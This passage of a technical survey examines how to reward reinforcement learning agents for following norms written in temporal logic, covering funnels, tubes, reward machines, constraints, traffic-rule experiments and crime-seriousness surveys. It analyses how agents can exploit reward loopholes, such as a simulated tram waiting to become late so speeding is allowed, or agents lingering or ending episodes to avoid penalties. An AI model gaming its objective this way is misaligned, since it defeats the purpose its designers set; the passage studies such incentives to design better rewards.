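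In another experiment, a simulated drone had to get within 5 cm of a goal in five seconds without rotating too fast. Each slice lasted only half a second, so no single reward could cover the full five seconds. The agent's learning curve rose faster than that of an agent with a hand-tuned reward, but each curve plots that agent's own reward on a normalised scale, so we can't tell from the curves which agent flew better.

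### Replacing memory with a clock

For some rules, the agent needs to know only the time. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, pay the agent

$$
r_t = \rho_\psi(s_t) + \gamma(t) - \rho_{\max}, \qquad \gamma(t) = (\gamma_0 - \gamma_\infty)e^{-lt} + \gamma_\infty .
$$

Here $\rho_\psi(s_t)$ is the score of the current state and $\rho_{\max}$ is the best possible score. The funnel $\gamma(t)$ narrows over time, which raises the score the agent needs to earn a positive reward. The rate $l$ is chosen so that the required score reaches zero when the rule takes effect.

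Suppose a car with a top speed of 100 km/h must drive at 50 km/h or less from the tenth second onwards. The margin ranges from −50 to 50, so $\gamma_0 = 100$. With $\gamma_\infty = 10$, the reward simplifies to $\gamma(t) - v$, and the speed at which it changes sign falls as follows.

| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is positive below (km/h) | 100 | 70 | 50 | 28 |

The funnel gives the car time to slow down, but it keeps narrowing after the deadline. At 20 seconds, a driver going a legal 49 km/h gets a reward of −21, so a negative reward doesn't always indicate a breach. Choosing $\gamma_\infty$ closer to 50 would reduce this problem, though the funnel would narrow more abruptly at first.

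The funnel also adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does, so in episodes of fixed length it cannot change which policy has the highest return. In this example, that policy is to stop as soon as possible. The funnel can affect the ranking of policies only in special cases, such as when several rules apply at once and the reward is the minimum of their separate funnel rewards.

Even so, when Saxena and colleagues trained a simulated robot to stay near one point during one time window and near another during a later one, it learned the task with the funnel but not without it. Since the windows did not overlap, the funnel probably made learning easier, for example by changing the scale of the rewards, rather than changing the goal.

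The paper also compares the funnel method with an earlier one that replaces the stored history with a few flags. The task was to stay within a distance of 1 from a given point for 200 steps. The funnel agent had a robustness of 0.938 and the flag agent 0.102, so both complied, but the funnel agent stayed much closer to the point. Each agent took just under four hours to train. The funnel method offers no formal guarantee and does not cover arbitrarily nested rules.

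*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, which shares an author with the funnel paper, extends the idea to all of STL. It replaces the funnel with a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. A separate program computes the tube before training, and the agent then needs only its current state and the time. For a ball-shaped tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $R(t)$, the reward is

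$$
r_t = k\,\bigl(R(t) - \lVert x_t - c(t)\rVert\bigr),
$$

which is positive inside the tube and highest at its centre. The constant $k$ sets the scale.

The guarantee depends on the agent staying inside the tube, and the reward doesn't ensure that it will. The reward for a box-shaped tube adds up a separate term for each dimension, so the agent can earn a positive reward with the cart outside its permitted range if the pole is well inside its own.

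The tests covered a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a simulated spacecraft, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. The cart had to swing its pole upright within five seconds, keep it there and visit two places on schedule. It briefly left the tube during the first visit, then recovered. On the spacecraft task, an earlier tube-based controller required more torque than the engines could supply, whereas the trained agent stayed within the limit. The tests include no success rates and no other reinforcement learning method, so they show that the approach can work but not how reliably it does.

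Distance from the tube is also a poor violation score, because a tube usually contains only one way of complying. The spacecraft could pass through either of two regions, but its tube had to lead through just one of them. Under the rule "leave a cyclist 1.5 m of room or drive at 30 km/h or less", a tube built around leaving room would penalise a driver who passed closely but complied by driving at 20 km/h.

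### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small set of states with transitions between them, and it runs alongside the environment. Events in the environment trigger the transitions, and each transition gives a reward. The agent observes the machine's state along with its own speed and position.

For a stop sign, the machine could start in a state called "not yet stopped" and move to "stopped" when the car stops. Crossing the line would then give a reward of 1 in the "stopped" state and −1 in the "not yet stopped" state. Adding the machine's state to the agent's observation makes the reward depend only on what the agent currently observes, rather than on the car's whole history.

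*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas as the events. To score a formula before its time window has ended, it uses a robustness interval, which contains every final score still possible. The table follows the speed norm in the five-second drive, assuming a top speed of 130 km/h.

| After reading | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
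|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 46 | 48 | 53 | 49 | 47 |
| Lowest possible score | −80 | −80 | −80 | −80 | −3 |
| Highest possible score | 4 | 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

At the third reading, the highest possible score falls below zero, so the machine can register a violation two seconds before the window closes. An event occurs when the lower end of the interval of possible scores rises to a chosen threshold or the upper end falls to a chosen threshold.

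Their first test was a grid world in which the agent had to pick up a key and then open a door. They trained five agents with a reward machine and five with the environment's usual reward, which is given only for opening the door. On the largest grid, 12 by 12 cells, the average reward was 0.98 with the reward machine and 0.20 with the usual reward. A success scores nearly 1 and a failure 0, so these averages correspond to five successes out of five and one out of five. The gap was smaller on most of the other grids, and on the 7 by 7 grid all ten agents succeeded.

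This result is better evidence for rewarding an intermediate step than for using robustness, because having the key is a yes-or-no fact and the baseline received no reward for picking it up.

The cart-pole test shows that reward machines can also create bad incentives. The cart had to visit a region on the left, then move to one on the right and stay there. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after the first visit and 10 in the final region. Some agents kept earning 2 per step and never went right. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues wrote an STL formula that was true if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, and they ended the episode whenever it became true. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some runs without this rule stayed at around 800.

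In a motorway simulation, the events included following another car too closely for ten steps and staying out of the right-hand lane for ten steps. Each event carries a fixed reward or penalty set by the designer. The margin determines whether the event has occurred but doesn't affect the size of the penalty, so a driver who is slightly too close receives the same penalty as one who is almost touching the car ahead.

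Bozkurt and colleagues build the machine automatically from the formula. Their machine can also start clocks, which it needs for rules with deadlines. For example, a driver might have to restore a safe distance within three seconds of losing it. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the machine splits into two branches. One keeps checking for further breaches, and the other starts a clock. The second branch moves to an accepting state if the gap recovers in time, and otherwise moves to a rejecting state and stays there. Where a formula contains "or", the agent chooses which option to pursue.

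The branches have a total weight of 1, divided equally at each split. At every step, the agent receives a small reward $r$ multiplied by the weight in accepting states, so a missed deadline permanently reduces its reward per step. The agent stores a list of clocks and weights instead of its full history. In the experiments, this list held up to 50 entries, and the machine treated any overflow as a violation.

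Imaginary measurement noise turns each margin into a degree of truth. In one worked example, a predicate counts as completely true at a margin of 0.5 or more, half true at a margin of 0, and completely false at −0.5 or less. An agent with a margin of 0.1 therefore counts as 60% inside its permitted region. The other 40% of the weight splits equally between watching and a new clock, so 80% of the weight is in accepting states. With $r = 0.1$, the reward is 0.08 instead of 0.1.

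This makes the reward graded only near the threshold. Margins of −0.5 and −50 have the same effect, so a serious breach lowers the reward no more than a moderate one that lasts equally long. The advantage for a norm is that no amount of extra caution can offset a breach, but the agent has no incentive to reduce a large violation unless it can bring the margin close to the threshold.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the return is exactly 1 only if the agent receives the full reward at every step. This is impossible for a rule such as "reach the region eventually", because the steps before arrival give no reward. Each of those steps multiplies later rewards by $1 - r^2$, so with $r = 0.1$ an agent that needs ten steps to arrive can get a return of at most about 0.90. The experiments used a constant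 discount factor of 0.99, while the proof requires one that varies with the machine's state.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks, ranging from a cart-pole to a robotic hand. In each, the agent had to move one measured position above 3 and then below −3 while always keeping it between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the agent to return to the centre within 30 steps of entering either target region.

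The baselines received robustness as a reward at every step. Each baseline either remembered the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or used a neural network with learned memory. Without the deadline, agents with reward machines quickly learned to satisfy the rule and outperformed the baselines on every task except one with a robotic arm, where the baselines were competitive. With the deadline, the baselines did much worse, while the agents with reward machines complied in all or nearly all test episodes.

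These experiments are good evidence that storing raw history works poorly for long tasks with deadlines. They are weaker evidence against robustness as a reward, because the two groups differed in both memory and reward. A baseline with the machine's memory and a robustness reward would have separated the two effects. The comparison also leaves out the funnel and the exponential reward of Aksaray and colleagues.

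Bozkurt and colleagues also trained agents with a version of their machine in which every predicate was simply true or false. These agents complied about as often as those trained with margins, but usually by a smaller margin. In Aksaray and colleagues' grid experiment, by contrast, graded scores raised compliance by 20 percentage points. Margins may make less difference in the machine because it already rewards progress through the rule.

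### The norm as a constraint

All these methods make the norm the agent's whole task, but a driver also has to reach a destination. One option is to add a reward for reaching the destination and give the norm a fixed weight. If the weight is too low, the agent breaks the norm whenever doing so increases its total reward, and if it is too high, the agent may hardly move.

Ikemoto and Ushio treat the norm as a constraint instead. Let $J_{\text{task}}$ be the expected return for the task, such as saving fuel, and $J_{\text{norm}}$ the expected return for keeping the norm. The agent maximises $J_{\text{task}}$ subject to $J_{\text{norm}} \ge c$, where the designer chooses the threshold $c$. Lagrangian relaxation turns this into a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle:

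$$
\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{task}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(J_{\text{norm}}(\pi) - c\bigr).
$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily breaking the norm is penalized. Training raises $\lambda$ while the policy $\pi$ falls short of the threshold and lowers it when the policy does better than required. The designer therefore chooses how much violation to accept, and training adjusts $\lambda$ to reach that level.

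Early in training, an agent may concentrate on the task and rarely comply with the norm. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore train it first on the norm's reward alone, then on both rewards. The agent's state includes recent history, as in Aksaray and colleagues' method, so it needs the same extra memory. A reward machine could replace this history, since the multiplier works with any reward for the norm.

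In this formulation, the reward for an "always" rule is $-1$ when the recent stretch breaks the inner rule and $-e^{-\beta}$ when it complies, which is close to zero for a large $\beta$. With a discount factor of 0.99, breaking the rule at every step would give a total discounted reward of $-100$. A threshold of $c = -1$ would therefore allow violations on about 1% of steps, with earlier steps counting more.

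This constraint limits how often the agent breaks the norm, but not how badly. A second at 51 km/h in a 50 zone uses as much of the allowance as a second at 90. An agent in a hurry would therefore do best to save its violations for the moments when it gains most from them, and then drive as fast as it can. Replacing the fixed penalty with the excess speed would remove this incentive, but a second at 90 would then count as much as 40 seconds at 51.

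## Do agents trained on robustness do what the norm asks?

Studies of real traffic rules do not yet show whether agents trained on robustness comply with the norm. The main study that trains on robustness does not report how often its planner broke the rules, and the studies that do report compliance used yes/no verdicts. Small calculations can still test the objective itself, and they show four ways the best-scoring behaviour can differ from what the norm requires.

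### Learning real traffic rules

A planner that looks two seconds ahead cannot avoid a breach that becomes inevitable more than two seconds before it happens. For example, a car overtaking a long truck may still be beside it when a no-overtaking zone begins. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, tried to help the planner anticipate breaches of three German motorway rules earlier. In order of priority, a car must keep a safe distance, stay in the rightmost lane where a sign bans overtaking, and not drive faster than traffic to its left unless that traffic is congested.

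Huang and colleagues adapted actor-critic learning, in which one neural network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the return from each state. They replaced the actor with an ordinary motion planner, which generates candidate trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. The critic's estimate lowers the cost of trajectories that lead to states with high expected robustness. Each rule has its own critic, trained for 20,000 steps on a reward that weights robustness by 10 and progress towards the destination by 8.

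The training used 100 scenarios from the highD motorway recordings. None contained a no-overtaking sign, so the researchers added one to each. Their baseline was the same planner using the current robustness instead of the critic's prediction.

By the end of training, the safe-distance critic explained about 90% of the variation in returns, while the critic for the rule about traffic on the left remained erratic. This measures how well a critic predicts its own reward, which includes progress as well as robustness. The researchers also mapped the scores across the road for a sign at 300 m. The baseline's score dropped from 250 m onwards, while the critic's estimate began to fall at about 230 m, and earlier in the left lane, where a car needs more time to move over. This pattern would be consistent with useful foresight, but the critic received the distance to any sign within 100 m, while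 the baseline detected signs only within 50 m, so part of the difference may come from better information.

Huang and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the baseline, but they report no violation rate for either planner. They also do not test the priority order. They trained the critics separately, and a planner that uses all three needs a weight for each.

*Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff, does report compliance. It used 2,000 scenarios of 40 seconds from the same recordings and kept 30% for testing. The rules covered safe distance, needless braking and speed limits. The agent earned reward mainly for reaching its destination and incurred a cost of 1 at every time step on which it broke any rule. A constraint multiplier kept the discounted total cost below 7.5. To guard against rare trips with a high total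 cost, the constraint applied to the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The table shows the percentage compliance in the test scenarios.

| | Safe distance | Braking | Speed limits | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, worst 90% of outcomes | 95 | 95 | 97 | 89 |
| Constrained, worst 50% of outcomes | 94 | 99 | 97 | 91 |
| Recorded human drivers | 90 | 99 | 65 | 42 |
| Unconstrained agent | 14 | 0 | 28 | 0 |

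The human figures are not quite consistent, because failure rates of 10%, 1% and 35% would leave at least 54% keeping all three rules. Still, the constrained agents clearly learned the rules, and they reached their destination in 91% of tests. The unconstrained agent's reward did not include the rules, so the comparison shows that the constraint works, but not whether a graded cost would work better or worse. Training did not converge with a cost limit of zero, which would forbid violations altogether.

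In November 2026, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues applied yes/no scores to the UK Highway Code in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. They started with a model that takes a camera image and text and outputs steering and throttle commands. They first trained it to imitate an automated driver in a simulator. They then used reinforcement learning with a score of 1 for each applicable rule the model followed and −1 for each one it broke, plus a penalty for departing from the automated driver's action.

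On about 3,600 test images, the best version passed 97.6% of the rule checks, up from 92.9% after imitation alone. The gains varied by rule. The best version always slowed for pedestrians who had priority, which the imitation-trained model never did. Compliance with the safe speed on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%. For following distance, the average score rose only from 0.75 to about 0.80, so violations fell from 12.5% to about 10%.

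These results come from checking predicted actions against recorded scenes, so the model's actions never affected what happened next. The same checker supplied the training reward. It counts a car as giving way if the car starts to slow down, whether or not it then lets the pedestrian cross. The best version braked in 38.7% of cases on straight roads, compared with about 30% for the two other versions trained by reinforcement learning. The rules presumably require some of that braking, but the checker does not test for needless braking.

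Robustness can also guide designers without serving as the reward. *ROVER* (2025) uses it to audit a trained policy, and the designers then revise the reward and retrain. Each rule is scored separately, so they can see trade-offs between rules. In one case, the average speed-limit violation fell from 11.45 to 5.25, but the worst fell only from 12 to 10. A second rule's worst and average violations both stayed at 19, and a third rule's average violation rose from 1.56 to 2.13.

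### A good average can include violations

The objection to average robustness by Bozkurt and colleagues applies to the following two drivers. One always travels at 49.9 km/h in a 50 zone. The other drives at 45 on four trips out of five and at 55 on the fifth. The first driver's robustness is always 0.1. The second driver's average is

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times (-5) = 3,$$

so an agent that maximises average robustness would choose to drive like the second, although the first never breaks the limit.

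Jones and colleagues offer a proof that, for certain "eventually" rules, the policy with the highest average robustness also has the highest probability of compliance. It mainly assumes that an agent tends to score higher the closer it gets to the target region, or the deeper it goes inside. But the proof varies the probability of success while holding the typical scores of successes and failures fixed, and a change of policy can change all three. Suppose a robot can choose between two target regions. It always reaches the small one and scores 0.1 there. It reaches the large one four times out of five and scores 5, but otherwise gets stuck and scores −5, for an average of 3. This robot can meet the proof's assumptions, yet the policy with the highest average robustness is to head for the large region, where it complies less often.

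A simple remedy is to cap the score at zero, so that the agent maximises the average of $\min(\rho, 0)$. The driver who always complies then gets 0, and the other gets $0.2 \times (-5) = -1$, because good trips no longer offset bad ones.

The capped score still trades the frequency of violations against their size. A driver who goes 0.5 km/h over the limit on every trip averages −0.5, while one who goes 10 km/h over on one trip in ten averages −1. The score therefore favours the driver who never complies, which may be right if small excesses hardly matter, but does not maximise compliance.

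An agent can instead maximise the probability of compliance directly. Wang, Li and colleagues apply a version of this to temporal robustness by maximising the probability that it reaches a chosen threshold. For a bus, this could be the probability of arriving early enough that it would still be on time after a further two-minute delay. A trip that exceeds the threshold by a wide margin then cannot make up for one that falls short.

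An agent trained on the probability of satisfying a rule gets no reward for near misses. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot had to visit each of two regions at least once every four time steps. After 1,200 training episodes, the agent trained on robustness satisfied the rule in every test, and the agent trained on the probability of satisfying it did so in none. With unlimited training, the second agent should have done at least as well as the first, but it received no reward until it found a complete solution by chance. Capping robustness at zero would avoid this problem because it leaves negative scores unchanged, so near misses still score higher than worse failures.

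Another option is to score only the worst outcomes, as Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff do with their costs. If we average the worst fifth of each driver's trips, the two drivers score 0.1 and −5. The designer then has to choose what share of trips to count, and the agent has to learn about events it rarely experiences.

### Credit for surplus margin

Under a limit of 50 km/h, driving at 45 has a robustness of 5, driving at 20 has 30, and standing still has 50. All three comply with the limit, but standing still scores highest.

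In practice, a reward for making progress would counteract this. Suppose an agent has to cover 1 km and loses 0.1 points for every second it takes. At 45 km/h the trip takes 80 seconds, so the agent gets $5 - 8 = -3$. At 20 km/h it takes 180 seconds, and the agent gets $30 - 18 = 12$. The best speed is about 19 km/h. The best speed rises with the time penalty and doesn't level off at the 50 km/h limit. It is about 50 km/h at 0.7 points per second and 60 km/h at 1 point per second.

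If the score is capped at zero, the best speed is exactly the limit of 50 for any time penalty up to about 0.69 points per second. Above that, the agent speeds, as it would without the cap, because the time it saves is worth more than the points it loses by speeding.

With this cap, the agent drives right at the limit, where a gust of wind or a speedometer error can push it over. The uncapped score encourages a buffer against such disturbances, which is what robustness was designed to measure. Capping the score at 2 instead of zero restores a buffer of 2 km/h, so in this example the agent drives at 48. However, a positive cap again lets good trips offset bad ones. With a cap of 2, the two drivers from the previous example score 0.1 and $0.8 \times 2 - 1 = 0.6$, so the one who sometimes speeds again scores higher. With a cap of 1, the scores are 0.1 and −0.2, and the compliant driver scores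 higher. How large a buffer the designer can allow therefore depends on how often, and by how much, the agent might break the rule.

A constraint can also remove the credit for surplus margin, since the agent gains nothing by exceeding the required level. But the constraint has to limit violations, because one that only required average robustness to be at least zero would accept the driver who speeds on every fifth trip and averages 3.

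When a rule has both a lower and an upper limit, rewarding extra margin favours the middle of the range. If a road requires a speed $v$ of at least 30 km/h and at most 50, the robustness is the smaller of $v - 30$ and $50 - v$, which peaks at 40. The law permits any speed in the range, but the agent earns the most reward at 40. Whether people give drivers credit for extra margin is an empirical question.

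### After the worst moment

Suppose an agent briefly reaches 80 km/h in a 50 zone while overtaking. The robustness of "always at most 50" is then −30 for the whole trip, whether the agent slows to 50 or continues at 70, so it has nothing to gain by obeying the speed limit, which still applies. Capping the score at zero doesn't help, because the score is already negative.

Adding up the excess at each moment restores the incentive to slow down. With one reading per second, a driver who spends one second at 80 and then returns to 50 has a total of 30. If the driver instead spends the next minute at 70, the total rises to $30 + 60 \times 20 = 1{,}230$.

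The drawback is that duration trades off against severity, so fifteen seconds at 52 km/h count as much as one second at 80 km/h.

A sum of penalties also favours short episodes. Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff compared their method with an earlier one, the worst-case soft actor-critic. Agents trained with the earlier method ended training with slightly lower total costs, but their episodes were shorter and their cost per time step was higher. When the constraint covered the worst half of outcomes, these agents left the road in 45.9% of tests, compared with 2.4% for the new method. Leaving the road ended the episode and stopped the costs, so a low total can come from a failed trip as well as a lawful one. The study does not show that the agents left the road for this reason, and the reward included a separate penalty for doing so.

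### Staying away from the premise

Consider the rule "if a pedestrian is within 20 m, drive at 20 km/h or less". A false premise also satisfies the rule, so its score is

$$\max(d - 20,\; 20 - v),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest pedestrian in metres and $v$ is the speed in km/h. A driver who passes a pedestrian at a distance of 10 m and a speed of 15 km/h does what the rule asks and scores 5. A driver doing 90 km/h with the nearest pedestrian 100 m away scores 80. Over a whole trip, one careful encounter limits the score to 5, so the agent does better on a route without pedestrians. A detour may be harmless here, but a similar score could teach a care robot to keep away from patients who might need help.

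Scoring the duty only while its premise holds, as suggested earlier for the safe-distance rule, also removes this incentive, because both drivers then get zero. Dagda and colleagues similarly leave rules that do not apply out of the reward.

The drawback is that the agent can no longer tell from the score that the rule is about to apply. A car still doing 50 km/h when a pedestrian comes within 20 m breaks the rule for about 10 m, even if it brakes at 8 m/s². Because the agent aims to avoid future penalties as well as present ones, it can learn to slow down earlier, but only from experience.

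It also matters whether the agent earns points for keeping a rule or only loses them for breaking one. Dagda and colleagues give a positive score for keeping an applicable rule, which is safe in their set-up because the model compares several actions in the same scene and cannot choose the next scene. But an agent that plans a whole journey could earn more by seeking out pedestrians to slow down for.

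An agent can still escape the duty by making its premise false. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this norm avoidance. The agent follows the formal rule but gets around its purpose. In an example from the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram waits at a stop to collect more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds.

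With a limit of 50 km/h, we could score this rule as the larger of two numbers, the minutes of delay and the number of km/h below the limit. A tram that runs on time at 49 km/h scores 1. A tram that runs two minutes late at 70 km/h scores 2, so robustness rewards the tram for being late. If we score the speed limit only while the tram is on time, both behaviours get zero, but the reward for extra passengers still makes waiting the better choice.

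The thesis tests remedies on six small problems, including the tram, a car facing a blocked road and a household trading electricity. A policy that only maximises reward behaves correctly in one of the six. The remedies keep separate estimates for different goals and rank the goals. The simplest remedy minimises violations first, then the use of exceptions the agent has brought about itself, and only then maximises reward. It holds the agent responsible for an exception if another action would have made that exception less likely. This remedy produces correct behaviour in four of the six problems.

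A second version gets five right by also looking for a fully compliant route to the agent's goal. The third gets all six right by allowing an exception that arose while the agent was pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than its best amount from a shared pool. The third version lets it buy from the grid if it ran short by sharing with neighbours, but not if it deliberately used less to qualify. This version requires a designer to specify which goals count as legitimate. The test problems are tiny and contain no chance events, so it is unclear how well the remedies would work on a road.

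### Punishing each violation

Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced restraining bolts, which give an agent extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a logical formula, regardless of the margin. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that the method can fail on conditional norms whatever reward the designer chooses.

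In their example, a merchant gets 50 points for collecting a resource and another 100 for each one it brings to market. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the merchant receives a reward $r$ on every step on which it does not break the norm. It starts in a dangerous area and has three main options. It can collect only ore, collect both ore and wood, or stay where it is and keep earning $r$ until its injuries end the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant prefers obeying the norm to ignoring it only if

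$$r > 50 + 100 \times 0.9^6 \approx 103.1.$$

But the merchant prefers completing its task to staying put only if $r$ is below about 60.0. No value of $r$ meets both conditions, so the merchant always does better by ignoring the norm or by procrastinating.

Rewarding an agent with robustness at every step can create the same incentive to linger, because a compliant agent then earns more the longer its episode lasts. Huang and colleagues similarly noticed that, without a reward for progress, the value of a state could fall as the car approached its destination, because fewer steps remained on which to earn reward.

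Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method with normative restraining bolts, which give no reward for compliance and subtract a fixed penalty for each violation. In the merchant example, any penalty above 103.1 would make obeying the norm the best option. The penalty has no upper limit, because staying in the dangerous area no longer earns a reward.

The problem of the worst moment also arose in another form. Once a trajectory contains a violation, the formula "a violation occurs at some point" remains true, so an agent penalized only once could offend again without further penalty. The method therefore resets after each violation. In one test, the merchant had to pass through a dangerous area at the start and could later choose whether to enter a second one. It avoided the second area, but would have entered it without the reset.

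A fixed penalty doesn't distinguish small breaches from large ones, but a second norm, which philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation, can specify what the agent should do after a breach. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary by the researchers themselves, gives the example of a driver who must keep 10 m from the vehicles in front and behind. If the car behind comes closer, the driver should slow down to leave more room ahead. A robustness reward would instead give the driver an incentive to reduce the shortfall. The extra norm specifies an action, while the graded score covers every distance without a separate rule for each.

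A fixed penalty for every second of violation can favour faster speeding, like the yes/no constraint in the previous section. In a 1 km zone with a 50 km/h limit, an agent breaks the limit for 60 seconds at 60 km/h and for 30 seconds at 120 km/h, so the faster trip gets half the penalty. Adding up the excess speed in each second instead gives totals of 600 and 2,100, so the faster trip gets the larger penalty.

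Restraining bolts use no margins, so they help show which failures come from robustness. Robustness gives credit for surplus margin and lets a very safe trip offset a violation, but both problems disappear once positive scores count as zero. Only the worst moment counts because "always" takes a minimum, although any method that punishes only the first violation has a similar problem. Procrastination and norm avoidance do not depend on margins. Even with a fixed penalty, the tram would gain by waiting, because being late makes its speeding legal.

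With any finite penalty, an agent may also still break the norm if the reward for doing so is large enough. If the merchant earned 200 points per resource at the market instead of 100, the penalty needed to protect the trees would rise from 103.1 to about 156. Neufeld and colleagues originally set their penalties by trial and error. Their later version, described by AIhub, ranks the norms and calculates penalties large enough to guarantee that an agent with an optimal policy breaks them as little as possible. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) adapts normative bolts to neural networks. These networks usually find only approximately optimal policies, so the guarantee may not hold for them.

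Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, enforce the rules instead of relying on reward alone. In simulated encounters between ships, their agent always followed the formalised collision rules, during training and afterwards. Agents given the rules only through their reward frequently broke them and collided, even after training. Enforcement stops an agent from breaking a rule to gain reward, but it covers only what the formula forbids, so it would not stop the tram from waiting until it was late enough to speed.

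## Do people judge a violation by its size?

Ranking violations by margin assumes that larger deviations are worse. Adding or averaging margins also assumes that they are worse in proportion to their size, so that driving 30 km/h over the limit is ten times as bad as driving 3 km/h over.

"Worse" can mean several things. Suppose a driver does 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. We could ask people how serious the incident was, how wrong it was to drive like that, how much the driver is to blame, or what punishment should follow, and the answers may differ even though the margin is the same. Seriousness usually covers both the act and its consequences. Wrongness concerns the act, even if nobody was hurt, while blame concerns the person, who may have misread a sign. Punishment is a further decision, which can depend on the drawbacks of punishing.

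### Seriousness grows slowly

The longest line of evidence comes from studies of how serious people think crimes are. In 1964 the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang borrowed magnitude estimation from psychophysics, the study of how sensations such as loudness relate to physical stimuli. The largest later study to use the method is the National Survey of Crime Severity, which interviewed 60,000 Americans in 1977. The Bureau of Justice Statistics published it in 1985. Interviewers told each person that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a seriousness of 10 and asked them to rate other crimes in proportion, with no upper limit, so a crime that seemed twice as serious should get 20. Each person rated 25 of the 204 crimes in the survey.

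Several of the crimes were thefts that differed only in the amount stolen. Stealing property worth \$10 from outside a building scored 1.7 on the survey's final scale, and stealing \$10,000 worth scored 11.0. The second theft was a thousand times as large, but people judged it only about six times as serious.

Sellin and Wolfgang had found the same pattern and described it with a power function,

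$$S = kV^{a},$$

where $S$ is the judged seriousness, $V$ is the value stolen, and $k$ and $a$ are fitted constants. With this function, stealing ten times as much multiplies the seriousness by $10^a$. A linear margin has $a = 1$, so it multiplies the score by 10.

In *Prosecutor Perceptions of Crime Seriousness*, Roth (1978) asked 909 American prosecutors to rate crimes in the same way and collected the exponents from earlier samples. The table adds the national survey and shows what each exponent implies.

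| Who judged | Exponent $a$ | Seriousness of a tenfold theft | Increase in theft that doubles seriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted felons, 1974 | 0.141 | × 1.4 | 136-fold |
| University students, 1964 | 0.165 | × 1.5 | 67-fold |
| Prosecutors | 0.206 | × 1.6 | 29-fold |
| Juvenile delinquents, 1974 | 0.240 | × 1.7 | 18-fold |
| National survey | 0.268 | × 1.9 | 13-fold |
| University students, 1974 | 0.287 | × 1.9 | 11-fold |
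| Linear margin | 1 | × 10 | 2-fold |

The exponent varies across samples but is far from 1 in all of them. One possible reason is that an extra dollar matters less when the sum is already large, though this cannot be the only one, because deaths follow a similar curve. In the national survey, a bomb that kills one person scores 43.9 and one that kills twenty scores 72.1. A factory that knowingly pollutes a city's water scores 19.9 if one person dies and 39.1 if twenty do.

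The exponent also depends on how people give their answers. In a laboratory test of the survey's method, 40 students rated 30 crimes twice, once with numbers and once by drawing lines of different lengths. If the two methods were equivalent, the exponent linking the two sets of answers would be 1. It was 1.6, and fell to 0.98 only after a correction for bias in how people draw lines. An exponent of 0.27 measured with numbers would be about 0.17 measured with uncorrected lines. The evidence that the curve is concave, meaning it flattens as the amount grows, is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent.

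Small differences in the exponent can greatly change the results when we use the curve to compare different kinds of offence. Roth calculated how much someone would have to steal for the theft to be as serious as an assault that causes a death. The amount was about \$1.2 million for the students of 1974, \$4.5 million for the prosecutors and \$1.7 billion for the felons. A designer who used this method to set an exchange rate between two norms would get very different rates from different groups.

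### Is there a jump at the line?

A power function with a small exponent rises steeply at first. If people judged excess speed as the national survey's respondents judged theft, they would judge driving 1 km/h over the limit to be about 35% as serious as driving 50 km/h over. Such a curve is hard to tell apart from one that jumps as soon as the driver exceeds the limit and then rises slowly.

Attempted crimes hint at a jump in seriousness, because they cause no loss but received most of the score of a completed crime that yielded \$10. Roth's prosecutors gave an attempted armed robbery 44.5 and a completed one 46.2. They gave an attempted burglary 19.0 and a completed one 22.6, but a simple theft of \$10 only 4.9.

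This differs slightly from a jump in a speed limit's score, because someone who attempts a burglary has already broken a different norm, and the amount stolen is not the right margin for that norm. To measure the jump directly, we would need ratings of acts that barely comply with a norm and acts that barely violate it, but these surveys asked only about offences.

Features with no margin can also matter more than the amount taken. Kern and Bales (1980), in *Measuring the Severity of Self-Reported Delinquency*, found that a weapon doubled the rated seriousness of a robbery. With the national survey's exponent, a thief would have to take thirteen times as much to double the rated seriousness of a theft.

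Some of Roth's prosecutors rejected the amount stolen as a guide altogether. They argued that a thief who enters an empty room will take whatever is there, whether it is \$50 or \$1,000. They gave more weight to the fact that a theft had taken place. A similar argument applies to some traffic margins. If two drivers follow equally closely and the car ahead of one of them happens to brake, that driver ends up with a smaller gap without having made a worse decision.

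### Two offences at once

The national survey includes some offences both separately and together, so people's judgements can be compared with the minimum and the sum. The table gives scores in the survey's units. "Worst only" is the larger of the two separate scores, which corresponds to taking the minimum of two robustness scores.

| Combined offence | Scores separately | Worst only | Sum | People's score |
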